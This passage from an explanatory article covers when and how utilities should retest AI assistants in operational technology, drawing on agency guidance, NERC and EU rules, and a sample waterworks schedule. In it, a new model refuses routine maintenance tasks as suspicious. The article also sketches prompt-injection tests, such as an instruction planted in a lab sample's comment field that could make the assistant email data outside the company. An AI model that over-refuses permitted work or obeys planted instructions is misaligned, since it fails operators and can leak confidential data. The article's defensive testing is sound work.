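*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the official advice most relevant to these problems, lists prompt injection and model drift among the risks. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote it with seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

The agencies recommend testing in stages. Operators start on test infrastructure, where simple simulations can be repeated quickly. They then move to more realistic systems outside production, including real hardware, and only then to the plant. Testing and monitoring continue once the system is in service. In the agencies' example, a tool with read-only access to plant data predicts when equipment will need maintenance. The operators log its inputs and outputs, watch for unusual predictions and regularly red-team it. If a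 read-only tool needs regular red-teaming, an agent that drafts control actions presumably needs at least as much.

They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. They also want people to be able to check an AI's output against another source, such as a different sensor or a voltage reading.

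Operators should set thresholds at which the plant falls back to conventional automation or manual control. This only works if staff still have the skills to run the plant that way, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode those skills. A fallback test should therefore include a shift run without the assistant, not just a check that it switches off.

The guidance also advises operators to seek contract terms under which suppliers disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice and let the operator disable AI features. Both terms would help a utility that needs to retest, though the agencies do not specifically ask suppliers to give notice of each new model version.

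The guidance is voluntary, and its main weakness is that it is vague about timing. The agencies use words such as "regularly" and "continuously" without giving intervals or pass marks. They also recommend updating models with new plant data to improve their accuracy. This may reduce drift, but each new version needs testing.

In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced that NIST would develop more detailed US advice, a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure that adapts its general AI risk framework to these operators. It says the profile will emphasise resistance to attack at every stage of a system's life, rigorous testing and fail-safe operation. One of its examples is a plant-monitoring system that detects when conditions move outside the range in which it has been verified, which could become a useful trigger for retesting. NIST's *Concept Note* page,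 last updated on 7 April, offers a mailing list and a community of interest for utilities that want to contribute, but no draft for them to follow yet.

### Do grid rules catch a model update?

In the US, large power stations and transmission companies must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC staff also audit some companies each year, using interviews, documents and site inspections.

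The staff report on the 2026 audits, released on 13 October, includes a lesson on AI. As Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* summarises it, AI tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot are increasingly embedded in networks that the standards cover, and companies generally control them but differ in how they handle the tools' access to protected systems and information. The report connects this access to existing rules on who may reach such systems and creates no new standard. The audits are confidential and cover only "several" companies, so the report shows that the tools are present but not how common they are.

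The standard on configuration changes, CIP-010-4, has a gap that matters more for retesting. For the more important systems, a company must keep a baseline record of five things:

- the operating system or firmware
- installed commercial or open-source software
- custom software
- open network ports
- security patches

Under the relevant NERC CIP standard, a utility must authorise any departure from the recorded baseline of software, ports and patches on its computers, and check which security controls the change could affect. If a supplier hosts the model on its own servers and replaces it overnight, the utility's software, ports and patches stay the same, so nothing in the record changes. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* makes this point, and the text of the standard supports it. Replacing a model installed on the utility's own computers would probably be easier to catch,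 since a new version should count as a change to installed software.

Ampyx Cyber proposes reopening the approval whenever the model version, permissions, connected data, human approval points or supplier-managed features change. The consultancy would benefit from the extra work, but the list is sensible and costs nothing to adopt.

Many utilities are outside these rules. The CIP standards do not apply to waterworks, and the legal definition of the bulk power system excludes local distribution networks. Companies that are covered remain responsible for compliance when they use a contractor or a cloud service. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) advises them to check third parties' compliance work carefully and to consider the compliance risk of cloud services.

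State regulators can reach companies that federal grid rules miss. New York began auditing AI use by gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* reports that 12 named utilities had until 16 November to list every use of AI and explain how they govern it. Retesting requires such a list, because nobody can retest a tool they don't know about. The list will go out of date for the same reasons tests do.

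### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. An assistant that drafts chlorine doses might well qualify, though one that only searches manuals usually would not.

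Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them and assign competent people to oversee them. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment of the system's compliance. This requirement comes closer than CIP-010-4 to covering model updates, but it excludes changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment. A provider could therefore try to avoid a new assessment by describing its future updates broadly enough.

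The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a utility should check the date in force before making plans.

### A fixed calendar or a trigger

Suppliers do not time model updates around a utility's testing schedule, so a model may change between annual tests, even though annual testing is easy to budget for and remember. CIP-010-4 already requires a vulnerability assessment of the more important grid systems at least every 15 months.

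Suppose updates arrive at random, λ times a year on average, and the utility tests every *T* years. Each test covers the version then in service. The expected share of time that the utility spends running a version it has not tested is

1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

With four updates a year, the results are:

| Time between tests | Share of time on an untested version |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 75% |
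| 3 months | 37% |
| 1 month | 15% |

Even monthly tests leave a gap, but the share falls to zero for updates announced in advance if the utility tests each version before switching to it.

The 2026 grid audits contain an example of a review tied to the wrong event. According to Ampyx Cyber, some companies brought new generation into service in phases and planned to wait for the last phase before registering with NERC. One operated above the size threshold for more than a year before it registered. A utility could make the same mistake with an AI project if it schedules the security review for "completion" while staff are already using each new feature.

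Triggers prompt retesting only after changes that somebody notices. A supplier may alter a model without changing its name, a sensor can drift for months without producing an event, and attackers do not announce what they have learned. A utility therefore needs triggers for known changes and scheduled tests for the rest.

Between larger tests, the utility can run a small automatic check each night that puts the same 50 questions and a few old attacks to the assistant and compares the results with their normal variation. A sudden shift across many answers suggests that something in the system has changed. Replaying old attacks is a poor way to estimate security against a new attacker, but it works here because detecting a change requires repeating the same test.

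The utility can also ask its supplier to keep it on one model version until it has tested the next. However, this may delay a security fix, and suppliers eventually retire old versions.

### A schedule for one assistant

Take the invented waterworks assistant that reads alarms, work orders and manuals and drafts chlorine doses. The company might plan its year like this:

| Event | What the company reruns | Staff days each time | Times a year |
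|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Direct tests of access rules, all regression tests, 200 ordinary tasks, two days of new attacks | 4 | 3 |
| Changed instructions or permissions | Direct tests of access rules, affected regression tests, 50 ordinary tasks | 1 | 4 |
| New tool or data source | Permissions, attacks through the tool, old attacks that could now use it | 3 | 2 |
| Seasonal change | Ordinary tasks with last year's readings, alarm floods with and without an attack | 2 | 2 |
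| Relevant new published attack | A version rewritten for the company's own documents | 1 | 6 |
| Annual review | Full exercise with testers who did not build the assistant | 10 | 1 |

The total is 42 staff days a year. The actual number would depend on the plant, but most events in the table need only part of the original exercise.

In March, the supplier offers a new model. It resists every old attack, and the access rules, which do not depend on the model, still block every forbidden command. But the assistant now handles only 160 of the 200 ordinary tasks correctly, down from 181, because it has started to treat routine maintenance instructions as suspicious. The new model would have passed if the company had tested only security. The company keeps the old model while the supplier investigates.

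In June, the company connects the assistant to a contract laboratory's database of water samples. A tester confirms that the assistant's account cannot write to the database, then plants an instruction in a sample's comment field. The team also repeats its old attacks, because an old injection can have new effects when the assistant gains a tool. For example, if the connection also allowed the assistant to email the laboratory, an instruction that previously distorted a summary might now make the assistant send confidential data outside the company.

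Autumn storms make the river muddy and raise the amount of chlorine the water needs. Before they arrive, the team replays readings from last year's worst storm and checks that the assistant does not treat the higher doses as errors and that a search no longer returns the summer procedure. The team also repeats the attack tests at storm-level alarm rates, when operators have the least time to examine each draft.

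When researchers publish a new attack, the team first checks whether it could reach the assistant at the waterworks. An attack through images is irrelevant if the assistant cannot read images. If the attack could reach it, a tester rewrites the attack as a supplier's advisory or a shift note rather than just copying the published wording, which the model's supplier may already have trained it to recognise. The tester revises the attack over several attempts and adds any version that succeeds to the regression tests.

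The company also decides in advance what it will do if a retest fails. If the new version drafts a wrong dose under attack, the drafting function stays off and operators set doses by the existing procedure. Document search can continue if it passes its own tests.

### Can small utilities afford this?

Compliance already takes a great deal of time. FERC (2026) estimated that reporting and paperwork under the CIP standards takes 833,369 hours a year across 1,492 US organisations, an average of about 560 hours each. Outside help is also shrinking, as CISA has ended six of its free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026). The head of the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, blamed severe budget cuts.

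A small water company that has not changed its default passwords should do that before spending money on prompt-injection testing. The attacks on small US towns exploited exposed controllers and weak passwords, and prompt-injection testing would not have stopped them. Such a company also has reason not to connect an AI agent to the plant yet, since the agent would add a second problem to one it has not solved. A utility that cannot afford to retest a dose-drafting assistant can restrict it to searching documents, which needs a much smaller testing schedule.

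The shortage of staff is harder to address. A good test needs control-room operators and process engineers, whom a plant can least spare during a storm or an outage. Automated tests can repeat attacks and ordinary tasks overnight, so engineers need to review only the results that changed. Utilities with the same supplier could also share attacks and split the testing of each new model. Shared results would not cover each plant's own permissions and documents, but those are often the easiest parts to test, because an access rule produces the same result every time.

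Repeated testing can also create false confidence. After 12 passes in a row, managers may treat the thirteenth test as a formality. The risk is greater if the supplier has seen the tests and tuned its model to them. Keeping some attacks secret from the supplier and writing new ones for each major update reduce this risk. Reporting how hard the testers tried also helps, because a pass after two days of new attacks is stronger evidence than a pass on last year's list.

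Finally, retesting can delay a repair. If a supplier fixes a serious flaw and the utility needs two weeks to test the new version, the flaw stays open for those two weeks. The utility can install an urgent fix immediately with the assistant's tools switched off, then switch them back on one at a time as the tests pass. Operators lose some convenience during testing, but the plant ran without the assistant before and should still be able to.
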